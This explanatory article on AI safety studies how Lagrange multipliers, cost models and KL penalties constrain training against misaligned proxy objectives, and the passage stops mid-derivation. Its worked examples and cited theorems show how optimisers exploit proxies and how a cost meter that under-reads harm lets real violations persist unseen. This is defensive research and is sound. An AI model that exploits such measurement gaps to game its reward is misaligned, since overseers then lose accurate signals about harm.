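# Lagrange Multipliers and Learned Critics as a Defence Against Misaligned Proxy Objectives

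## The basic ideas: proxy, target, constraint, multiplier and critic

A Lagrange multiplier is a number that weighs a constraint against an objective in an optimisation problem. It has a safety application in machine learning, where training adjusts a system's parameters step by step to raise or lower some number that rarely covers everything the designers care about. Clicks are easy to count, for instance, but a recommender system that maximises them may leave its users worse off. The quantity that training improves is the *proxy objective*, and the quantity that the designers care about but the proxy leaves out is the *target metric*. A proxy is misaligned to the extent that pushing it further damages the target metric. Formal work describes conditions under which a strong optimiser will damage whatever its objective omits.

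Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary policy, states that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise; extreme proxy values lie where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds; the intervention changes the causes that linked the proxy to the goal; or an agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

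One defence is to measure the quantity that the proxy omits, set a limit on it, and use a Lagrange multiplier to adjust how heavily that limit counts during training. The multiplier rises while the measured quantity breaks the limit and falls while it is within the limit. A second learned model, called a critic, often measures the quantity. Whether this defence works depends on whether the multiplier responds to the real shortfall in the target metric or only to the measured one.

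### Constraints, fixed penalties and the Lagrangian

A *constraint* is a requirement that a measured quantity stay at or below (or at or above) a stated value, the *limit*. The *measured violation* is how far the measured quantity is past the limit. The *true violation* is how far the target metric is past it. The two are equal if the instrument measures the target metric perfectly.

The simplest way to bring a constraint into training is to add a *fixed penalty* to the loss, which is the measured quantity multiplied by a weight chosen in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is usually the wrong default when the requirement is non-negotiable, partly because the right weight is hard to choose. A limit such as "at least half the network's weights must be zero" has a plain meaning, but the penalty weight needed to achieve it depends on the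 scale and shape of everything else in the loss. In the example they reproduce, finding a penalty weight that reached the 50% target took five training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach it in one.

They also give a case in which no fixed weight works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit less than 1. The best permitted answer lies exactly on the limit. With any fixed weight below 1 on sin x, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. With any weight above 1, it is at x = 0, which is more cautious than the constraint requires. This happens because both functions curve downward over this range. In convex problems, roughly those whose loss and constraint functions are bowl-shaped or straight, a fixed penalty reaches the right answer if someone already knows the right weight. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to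 fixed penalties for soft preferences.

The Lagrangian method makes the weight a variable. For a loss to be minimised, the *Lagrangian* is

loss + multiplier × (measured quantity − limit).

The optimiser chooses parameters that make this expression small, while the multiplier, which may not go below zero, moves so as to make it large. If the measured quantity is over the limit, a larger multiplier makes the expression larger, so the multiplier goes up. If the measured quantity is under the limit, the multiplier goes down. The rule for each step is

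new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × measured violation),

with the measured violation counted as negative when there is slack. The optimiser then takes its own step using the new multiplier. Mathematicians call the parameters the primal variables and the multipliers the dual variables, so the joint updating goes by the name of *primal-dual dynamics*. A problem with several constraints has one multiplier for each.

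As long as the multiplier stays above zero, the "max" in the rule has no effect, so the multiplier equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all the violations measured so far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that engineers call this rule integral control, in which a controller acts on the accumulated error and not only on the latest one. They also show that it makes the constrained quantity overshoot and oscillate. Because the "max" stops the multiplier from falling below zero, a long run of safe behaviour brings it down to zero but does not offset later violations.

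### A worked example

Suppose a system chooses a number x, which might be the intensity of some activity. Its proxy objective is to minimise the loss (x − 3)². The activity does harm equal to x, and the designers want harm of at most 1. If the system minimises only the proxy loss, it chooses x = 3, where the loss is zero and the harm exceeds the limit by 2.

With the constraint in place the Lagrangian is

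L(x, λ) = (x − 3)² + λ(x − 1),

where λ is the multiplier. For a given λ the best x is the point at which the slope in x is zero: 2(x − 3) + λ = 0, or x = 3 − λ/2. The limit holds with equality at x = 1, and this requires λ = 4.

The update rule reaches these values without anyone solving the equation. Suppose the step size is 1, the multiplier starts at 0, and the optimiser finds the best x after every update. At first x = 3 and the violation is 2, so the multiplier becomes 2. Then x = 2 and the violation is 1, so the multiplier becomes 3. Next x = 1.5 and the violation is 0.5, so the multiplier becomes 3.5. The violations continue to halve, and the multiplier converges to their sum, which is 4.

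The pair x = 1, λ = 4 is a *saddle point*. The lecture notes *Games and Duality* explain the idea as a game in which one player pays L(x, λ) to the other. At a saddle point, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. With λ held at 4, the Lagrangian simplifies to (x − 1)² + 4, so any x other than 1 makes it larger. With x held at 1, the term in λ vanishes and the Lagrangian is 4 for every λ. Not every such game has a saddle point, and the notes add that whether one exists depends on the function and the strategies available.

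The multiplier of 4 is also the rate at which the best permitted loss falls as the limit loosens. If the designers moved the limit from 1 to some other value d below 3, the best permitted loss would be (d − 3)². At d = 1 this loss is 4, and it falls at a rate of 4 per unit increase in d. Moving the limit to 1.1, for example, lowers the loss to 3.61, a drop of 0.39. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in *Convex Optimization* that the multiplier equals this rate whenever the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value and that value changes smoothly with the limit. Economists call the multiplier a *shadow price*. In the standard example, also used in the lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a firm makes goods from a limited stock of raw materials, and the multiplier on each material is the most the firm would pay for one more unit of it.

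A constraint that does not bind has a shadow price of zero. If the designers had set the limit at 5, the system would choose x = 3 even without the constraint, and the multiplier would settle at 0. The general rule, which Boyd and Vandenberghe call complementary slackness, is that at the solution the multiplier can be positive only when the measured quantity is exactly at its limit.

### The same example with a faulty meter

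Now suppose the meter under-reads harm by 0.5, so that real harm of x shows up as x − 0.5. The multiplier update uses only this reading. If the multiplier starts again from zero, the measured violations are 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on, which add up to 3. Training settles at x = 1.5 with a multiplier of 3. The meter then shows harm of exactly 1 and no violation, but the true violation stays at 0.5 however long training continues.

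A meter that always shows zero harm gives a worse result. The measured "violation" is −1 at every step, so the floor keeps the multiplier at 0 and the system stays at x = 3. The proxy would produce the same values with no constraint.

Other faults have different effects. If the meter shows half of the real harm, training settles at x = 2, where the reading is 1. The multiplier is still 4, as with the accurate meter, because two effects cancel. Extra harm raises the proxy only half as fast at x = 2 as at x = 1, but a given multiplier also penalises each unit of real harm half as much. The table compares the cases.

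| What the meter shows | x after training | Multiplier | Measured violation | True violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (accurate) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x − 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x/2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| always 0 | 3 | 0 | none (slack of 1) | 2 |

A reader cannot work out the last column from the columns for the multiplier and the measured violation. A multiplier of 4 goes with full compliance in one row and with harm at twice the limit in another. A multiplier of zero appears both when the proxy happens to be harmless and when the meter misses the harm altogether. Where the meter's error is a constant offset, greater under-reading lowers the multiplier while the real harm increases.

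With the constant offset, a fixed penalty of 4 would work better than the adaptive multiplier. Subtracting 0.5 from every reading does not change how the reading varies with x, so the fixed penalty would still produce x = 1. The adaptive multiplier is affected because it depends on the level of the reading, and it falls once the reading is below the limit. The fixed penalty's advantage is narrow, since the designers would have needed an accurate meter to find the value 4, and a fixed penalty has no effect with the blind meter either.

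### Three senses of "tracking misalignment"

People who say that a multiplier "tracks" misalignment can mean any of three things, and the example separates them.

The multiplier accumulates measured violation by construction, except that it cannot fall below zero, and it does so whether or not the measurement is accurate. The training curves in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which trains a language model under a limit on harmfulness, show this clearly. The multiplier first rises because the model's cost exceeds the threshold, then declines once the cost has dropped below it. Such a curve is good evidence that the update rule works as intended, but it doesn't show whether the cost was the right quantity to accumulate.

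The multiplier at the solution also gives the exchange rate between the proxy and the constraint. It carries information about misalignment, because a high multiplier means that loosening the limit slightly would improve the proxy a lot, and that the designers give up a lot of measured performance to hold the limit. But the multiplier is measured in units of proxy per unit of measured harm, so its value depends on how each is scaled. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged and multiplies the ideal multiplier by the same constant. In the example, doubling the loss to 2(x − 3)² would double the multiplier to 8 and leave x at 1. So a system with a multiplier of 8 is not necessarily more misaligned than one with a multiplier of 4.

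The remaining sense is that the multiplier follows the true violation, rising for as long as the target metric is over the limit and stopping only when the metric is back within it. A defence against a misaligned proxy needs this property, but the update rule does not provide it. With the meter that reads 0.5 too low, the multiplier stops at 3 while the true violation persists, even though the multiplier is a perfect running total of the measured violations and a correct shadow price for the measured constraint. The defence therefore depends on whether the meter stays accurate in the region to which the optimiser moves.

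### Policies, human feedback and the KL penalty

Here the optimiser chooses behaviour rather than a single number. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. Stooke and colleagues use a version with a limit, the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each step may also incur a cost and the policy must maximise expected reward while keeping expected cumulative cost within the limit. Because the aim is now to maximise, the Lagrangian becomes the reward minus the multiplier times the excess cost.

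A language model's policy assigns probabilities to possible responses to a prompt, but no environment provides a reward. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* supplies one. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which response they would prefer, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) observes that one reward function may not be enough when helpfulness and harmlessness compete. In this setting, the reward model is the proxy objective, and harm is a natural target metric to constrain.

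Training of this kind normally includes a *KL penalty* as well. This is a charge for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before the reinforcement learning began. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The full objective then takes the form

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit) − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy),

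where β sets the size of the charge. The KL term depends only on distance from the reference policy. It makes no distinction between harmful and harmless changes.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, for a fixed multiplier, the best policy reweights the reference policy's probability for each response according to the response's net reward. In the notation used here, the weight is exp((reward − λ × cost)/β). When λ is zero, this is ordinary training from human feedback. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β is 1. Response A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and response B has a reward of 1 and no cost. At λ = 0, the trained policy produces A about 2.7 times as often as B. At λ = 1, it produces them equally often, and at λ = 2, it produces B about 2.7 times as often as A. But if the cost model mistakenly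 gives A a cost of zero, the policy favours A at every value of λ.

### Three kinds of learned critic

Researchers use the word "critic" for several different things, and an error in each enters at a different place.

In reinforcement learning, a *cost critic* estimates the future cost that a policy will incur from a given situation onwards, which helps the policy learn from delayed consequences. Earlier work had used one estimator for reward and cost combined. Stooke and colleagues keep a separate one for cost because the multiplier that joins the two can change quickly. Their algorithm updates the multiplier using the average of the costs that the simulator returned in recent episodes, not directly from the critic's output. A bad cost critic can mislead the policy's learning, but the resulting violations still count towards the multiplier's running total.

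A *cost model* scores a finished output for harm or some other quality the proxy omits. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, trains one on human judgements of harmlessness, separately from the reward model for helpfulness. The Lagrangian in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows that the cost model's score is used in the penalty on each response and is also compared with the limit to adjust the multiplier, so there is no second measurement to check it against. The cost model is the closest counterpart to the meter in the worked example, and the faults in the table apply to it directly.

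An *adversarial critic* looks for faults instead of scoring a quality fixed in advance. In *RLAC* (2025), a method for training language models on open-ended writing tasks, the critic takes the instruction and the model's output and proposes a requirement, in ordinary language, that the output probably fails. An outside validator checks whether it does fail, and the result is used to train the generator to satisfy such requirements and the critic to find ones the generator misses. This too is a game between a minimiser and a maximiser, but the critic chooses which requirement to test next, whereas a multiplier changes the weight on a constraint already written down. This can expose a weakness that a static scorer would overlook, provided that the critic can propose a requirement that captures the weakness and the validator judges it correctly.

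## What theory says about a metric that the objective leaves out

The designers in the earlier faulty-meter example knew which harm to measure. Often, though, designers leave a quantity out of the objective because they cannot measure it or never thought of it. Mathematical work shows how a strong optimiser affects such a quantity, and when a general limit on optimisation can make up for the missing constraint.

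### When an omission becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. The proxy counts only some of them. The attributes all draw on a limited budget, so past some point increasing one means reducing another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The model assumes that the optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as the budget allows, but makes no assumption about the route it takes.

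Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement. The system starts with high diversity and well-being. As it optimizes the proxy, utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the proxy is any other pair of attributes.

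The opening theorem is that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one ended above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which could be used to increase a counted attribute and raise the proxy. The proxy would therefore not have been at its maximum.

Life at the floor may be tolerable, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it is not. The condition concerns the set of all states that fit the budget and provide at least a given level of utility, ignoring the floors. This set must be *compact* for every level of utility. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or takes utility below the level. If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that the floor on an omitted attribute is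 low enough.

The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy score in the set, which exists because the set is compact. From that state, cutting an omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise a counted one, as long as the floor permits the cut. The new state fits the budget and has a higher proxy score than anything in the set, so it lies outside the set and its utility is below the chosen level. An optimiser that drives the proxy to its maximum will pass the best score in the set and leave the set behind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, some incomplete proxy has a route to its maximum along which utility keeps returning to at least the chosen level.

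Compactness typically holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. Compactness follows if each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums of per-attribute terms, and every attribute's marginal cost stays at or above some positive amount.

### Twelve units and three attributes

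Suppose 12 units of a resource are divided among three attributes, each of which must receive at least 0.01. Utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so it falls steeply as any of them nears zero.

| What training maximises | First | Second | Third | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 |
| First attribute only | 11.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −6.73 |
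| First attribute, with the second held at 4 | 7.99 | 4 | 0.01 | −1.14 |
| First attribute, with the second and third held at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 |

The example satisfies the compactness condition if the attributes are the logarithms themselves. None of the three can exceed the logarithm of 12, so none can fall very far while their sum stays above a given level. Lowering the floor can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. With a floor of 0.00001, the proxy that counts only the first attribute gives −20.5.

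The damage may not show early on. Suppose three attributes start at 2, 5 and 5, where utility is 3.91, and the optimiser takes equally from the second and third to raise the first. The proxy rises throughout, but utility rises only until the attributes reach 4, 4 and 4, where it is 4.16. Utility then falls to 3.47 at 8, 2 and 2, and collapses as the second and third attributes approach zero.

Holding the second attribute at 4 recovers about half of what the proxy lost. The third attribute still ends at its floor of 0.01, and no other limit on the second can compensate, because the best split of the remaining 11.99 units gives only −1.02.

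The constraint can lower utility if the optimiser stops short of its maximum. Suppose it stops when the first attribute reaches 7.99. Without the constraint, it takes equally from the other two attributes, which leaves each with about 2 units and gives a utility of 3.47. If the constraint holds the second attribute at 4, the whole amount has to come from the third, which neither the objective nor the constraint covers, and utility is −1.14.

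The multiplier does not reveal this. Reserving one more unit for the second attribute lowers the proxy by exactly one unit, so the constraint's shadow price is 1. It would still be 1 if another constraint protected the third attribute.

### Freezing the omitted attributes, or changing the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the optimiser keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. The designers use true utility as the proxy, with the omitted attributes fixed at those values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. A constraint that sets its limit at today's level gives one listed attribute similar protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that extending this protection to a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. Freezing can also prevent any improvement. If the 12 units start out as 2, 5 and 5, and the last two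 attributes are frozen, the first cannot grow because the budget is already spent.

The other remedy lets people replace the proxy, or switch the optimiser off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees no benefit, because the optimiser could trade a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacted. The safest plan in the worst case is therefore to switch it off at once. Guaranteeing improvement requires two more assumptions: the optimiser reduces omitted attributes only to increase counted ones, and it moves slowly compared with the people supervising it. Under these assumptions, if the proxy counts the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, utility rises for some distance, and people then choose a new proxy.

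Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the proxy at each stage covers the most and least sensitive attributes while the others stay frozen, the process converges to the best possible state. For example, if three attributes start at 2, 5 and 5, the first proxy covers the first two and brings both to 3.5. The next proxy covers one of these and the third attribute, and brings both to 4.25. Utility rises from 3.91 to 4.12 and then 4.15, close to the maximum of 4.16. These results assume compactness and smooth functions, with concave utility (returns never increase) and convex cost (marginal cost never falls).

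### Neth's objection

In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that incomplete proxies tend to fail but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation. In one respect it is too weak, because it implies harm only if the features can fall low enough, and they may not be able to. Neth's example has two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero. Utility is x + y, the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20, and the proxy counts only x. Maximising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, where utility is 4.25. Compactness holds wherever the optimisation starts, but this result is a loss from (3, 3), where utility is 6, and an improvement from (2, 2), where utility is 4.

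In another respect the condition is too strong, because it rules out every utility function that has a lowest possible value. At that value, all affordable states count as good enough, and the set of affordable states is unbounded once the floors are ignored. But proxies can fail even when utility has a lower limit. For example, Neth maps x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function that preserves the ranking of states. The proxy still leads to the same poor corner, but compactness no longer holds.

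Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* requires that at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every best feasible state. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Neither condition requires utility to have a meaningful scale, since Actual Balance uses only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance uses only the set of best ones.

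Actual Balance seems the more useful condition for judging a constraint, because it can be applied to any attribute the designers still leave out. In the 12-unit example, any allocation with the third attribute at its floor gives at most −1.02, while the even split gives 4.16. Actual Balance therefore holds for the third attribute whether or not a constraint protects the second. However, like the theorem it builds on, the condition concerns the long run and cannot be used to predict how quickly the harm arrives.

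Neth is also sceptical of changing the proxy as conditions change. Choosing the right attributes at each stage requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest plan is to stop optimising whenever true utility starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to observe if the effects are delayed or other events also change utility.

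### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the point through the polytope in the proxy's direction.

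If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, both rewards rise at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward may fall along that direction. Each new face bends the path again and reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance, so the risk that the true reward falls grows as optimisation continues.

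On a flat map, for example, the proxy might point due east and the true reward 60 degrees north of east. Each unit travelled east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. If the path then meets a wall running 60 degrees south of east, each unit travelled along the wall still adds 0.5 to the proxy but takes 0.5 off the true reward, because the path is now 120 degrees away from the direction of the true reward.

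Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. It requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector.

The reasoning assumes the worst case. If the path has turned away from the proxy by some angle, the true reward could lie up to θ on the other side of the proxy, and moving along the path would lower the true reward if the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees. On the map, the proxy gain along the wall is 0.5, which is less than sin 60° (about 0.87), so training stops at the wall. But if the true reward had pointed 60 degrees south of east, the wall would have led straight towards it, and stopping would have missed a large gain.

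They tested the idea in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it does not estimate how common the effect is elsewhere. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

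The rule needs θ but not a running measurement of the omitted metric. Estimating θ takes some knowledge of the true reward, such as expert judgements. If the supplied bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no early stopping, and if it is too large, training stops sooner than necessary. The method also needs to know how often the policy takes each action, which is hard to estimate in large environments.

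### Light and heavy tails

Another approach is to model the proxy as the true value plus an error and study how often the error is very large. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Power laws are the standard example, while normal distributions have light tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suppose that someone picks only the candidates with the highest measured scores. As long as the error is independent of the true value, its tail largely decides what happens:

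- With normal errors and normally distributed true values, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates fades very slowly, and stricter selection keeps improving the true value.
- With exponential errors and a bounded true value, improvement stops at a plateau. Further selection is useless but harmless.
- With power-law errors and a bounded true value, the correlation turns negative. The average true value rises, then falls back to what a random choice would give.

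A candidate with a low true value needs a larger error to pass a high threshold. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it is likely to overshoot, so the highest scores tend to go to the worse candidates. Exponential errors overshoot by the same average amount however large the error has to be, so the score stops carrying information about true value.

Whether the score's error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy the error's tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has a heavier tail where the true value is worse. Selecting for high scores then lowers the average true value without limit.

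### Why a KL penalty can fail

The KL penalty, which grows with distance from the reference policy, is one general limit on optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If true utility is light-tailed, it can hardly change at such small distances, so the reward gain is almost entirely error.

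These policies produce outputs with enormous errors, but very rarely. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produces errors above 1,000,000 in one of every 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. If the probability of an error above t were instead e^(−t), a light tail, both policies would have a divergence of about 10.

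A constraint on average harm might not stop such a policy either. If a cost model scores every output between 0 and 1, outputs that appear once in 100,000 can add at most 0.00001 to the average cost, which almost any slack in the limit would allow. The constraint could still curb common harms, but it would not show that the reward was spurious.

The theorem proves that these policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during ordinary training with a fixed penalty, in which case true utility may grow too. They are more worried about systems that adjust the penalty weight to hold the divergence near a target, which makes the weight a multiplier on a divergence constraint. Using a toy model rather than a proof, they argue that at a fixed divergence the optimiser gains most by making rare errors more extreme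 and letting ordinary quality decline.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty provably raises expected utility without limit. This result also depends heavily on independence. In one counterexample, errors occur only when utility is between −1 and 1, and strong selection keeps utility in that range even though all the tails are light.

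Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit at low divergence. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 for a reward gain of less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Earlier experiments had found true performance falling as training pushed up the scores of small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on true utility, a case their favourable theorem excludes.

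Another option is to bound the reward, which rules out this kind of failure but can introduce a new misalignment. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with bounded rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from the tail results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They also suggest that severe failure is the default. The theorems support caution, but they do not show that. Severe failure follows from particular tails or kinds of dependence, and ignorance of the error's distribution is not evidence that the error has them. The theorems also do not determine where to set the limit. That would take either a bound on the angle between proxy and true reward or knowledge of how the error behaves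 at extreme scores, and both require some information about the metric that the objective left out.

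## Primal-dual dynamics and when they settle

In the worked example with the accurate meter, training reached the saddle point because the optimiser found the best x after every change in the multiplier. Neural network training cannot do that, because it takes only one small step before the multiplier moves again, and the next step starts from parameters that suit neither the old multiplier nor the new one. Whether the parameters and the multiplier still settle depends on how fast the multiplier moves and on the shapes of the loss and the constraint, and in some very simple cases they never settle.

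### Prices and excess demand

Economists worked out these dynamics decades before anyone trained large neural networks. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz set out the differential equations in *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima* (1951), written for the RAND Corporation. With Hirofumi Uzawa, they gathered the main results in their 1958 book *Studies in Linear and Non-linear Programming*. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) also credits a 1956 paper by Kose.

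Arrow and Hurwicz describe an economy with a central board, a manager for each production activity and a price-fixing authority for each commodity. The board announces how much society would gain from a little more of each activity. Each manager expands their activity at a rate equal to that gain minus the marginal cost at current prices. Each authority raises its price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, and excess demand is the measured constraint violation.

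The procedure is a version of *tâtonnement*, or groping towards equilibrium, a term from Léon Walras, the founder of general equilibrium theory. Uzawa (1960), in *Market Mechanisms and Mathematical Programming*, used two formulations of it to solve optimisation problems. According to an account published by the Econometric Society, Arrow and Hurwicz realised early on that it was hard to prove that the process converges in general.

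Arrow and Hurwicz most valued how little each participant had to know. A price-fixer needs only the excess demand in one market. For a safety constraint, this is also the weak point, because false demand figures lead to the wrong price.

### The two equations

The analysis is easiest if the steps are so small that x and the multiplier λ change continuously. With L(x, λ) for the Lagrangian, the equations are

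rate of change of x = −(slope of L in x)

rate of change of λ = k × measured violation, with λ held at 0 when it would otherwise go below.

The constant k sets how fast the multiplier moves relative to the optimiser. The first equation is gradient descent. The second is gradient ascent, because the slope of L in λ is the violation. The floor at zero is called a *projection*. For convex problems with linear constraints, *On the Arrow-Hurwicz differential system for linearly constrained convex minimization* (2023) notes that the points where both rates are zero are exactly the saddle points. So if the motion stops in such a problem, it stops at a solution for the measured constraint.

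Uzawa, in *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, a chapter of the 1958 book, replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps and added a variant. In the original Arrow–Hurwicz method, both variables take a small step together. In Uzawa's variant, the optimiser solves its own problem completely before each multiplier step. The worked example used this variant, and each update there multiplies the gap between λ and its final value of 4 by 1 − (step size)/2. A step size of 1 halves the gap each time, and a step size of 2 closes it in one update. With a step size of 3, the multiplier goes from 0 to 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75, overshooting each time but still converging. With a step size of 4, it alternates between 0 and 8 and never converges, while x alternates between 3 and −1.

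### Why the distance shrinks in convex problems

The proof that the continuous motion converges tracks the distance to the saddle point (x\*, λ\*). Take k = 1 and let D be half the squared distance, the quantity that Arrow and Hurwicz used in 1951. As the pair moves, D changes at the rate

−(x − x\*) × (slope of L in x) + (λ − λ\*) × (slope of L in λ).

If L is convex in x, it lies on or above its tangent, so the first term is at most L(x\*, λ) − L(x, λ). Because L is linear in λ, the second term equals L(x, λ) − L(x, λ\*). Adding them cancels L(x, λ), so the total is at most L(x\*, λ) − L(x, λ\*). At a saddle point, L(x\*, λ) ≤ L(x\*, λ\*) ≤ L(x, λ\*), so the total is at most zero and the distance cannot grow. If the loss is strictly convex, the distance falls whenever x differs from x\*. The result still holds with the floor, because λ\* is never negative and stopping at zero leaves λ closer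 to it than going below would.

In the example with loss (x − 3)² and x at most 1, the rate is −2(x − 1)². The multiplier does not appear because its effect on x and the effect of x on it cancel, so only the curvature of the loss moves the pair towards the solution.

Discrete steps add a term proportional to the square of the step size, and this term always pushes the pair away from the saddle points. Uzawa therefore proves a slightly weaker result for the Arrow–Hurwicz method. For any neighbourhood of the saddle points, however small, some step size keeps the distance falling until the pair is inside, and the pair then stays there. Uzawa's variant converges all the way with a small enough fixed step if the constraints are linear. *On the Exponential Stability of Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics* (2018) shows that the distance falls exponentially in the continuous version if the loss is smooth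 and strongly convex (its curvature never drops below some positive amount) and the constraints are linear.

### How fast the multiplier should move

In the example, the equations are

rate of change of x = −2(x − 3) − λ

rate of change of λ = k(x − 1).

To find how the pair behaves near the saddle point, substitute a deviation proportional to e^(st). It fits only if s satisfies the *characteristic equation*

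s² + 2s + k = 0,

so s = −1 ± √(1 − k). The real part of s determines how quickly the deviation dies out, and an imaginary part means oscillation. Up to k = 1 both roots are real and negative, and the approach is smooth. Above k = 1 the roots are complex and the pair oscillates with shrinking swings. The table follows three runs that start at x = 3 with a multiplier of 0.

| Multiplier speed k | Approach | Time until the violation falls to 0.1 | Lowest x |
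|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | smooth | 59 | stays above 1 |
| 1 | smooth | 4.7 | stays above 1 |
| 5 | damped oscillation | 1.0 | 0.58 |

When the multiplier updates slowly, the system does not oscillate, but it violates the limit throughout the run. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs in reinforcement learning have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so training may pass through many policies that violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Raising k above 1 makes the oscillations more frequent but does not make them die out sooner, because the real part of s stays at −1.

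In the run with k = 5, x first reaches the limit at time 1.0, when the multiplier peaks at 5.6. The multiplier passes 4 because it rises as long as there is any violation. It then pushes x down to 0.58 and falls while x is below the limit, which lets x drift back over the limit to 1.09. The multiplier lags the violation by about a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag between cost and multiplier when they trained a simulated robot.

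### A linear objective never settles

Now replace the loss by −x, so that the proxy rewards more x without end, and keep the limit at 1. The saddle point is x = 1 and λ = 1, and the characteristic equation becomes

s² + k = 0.

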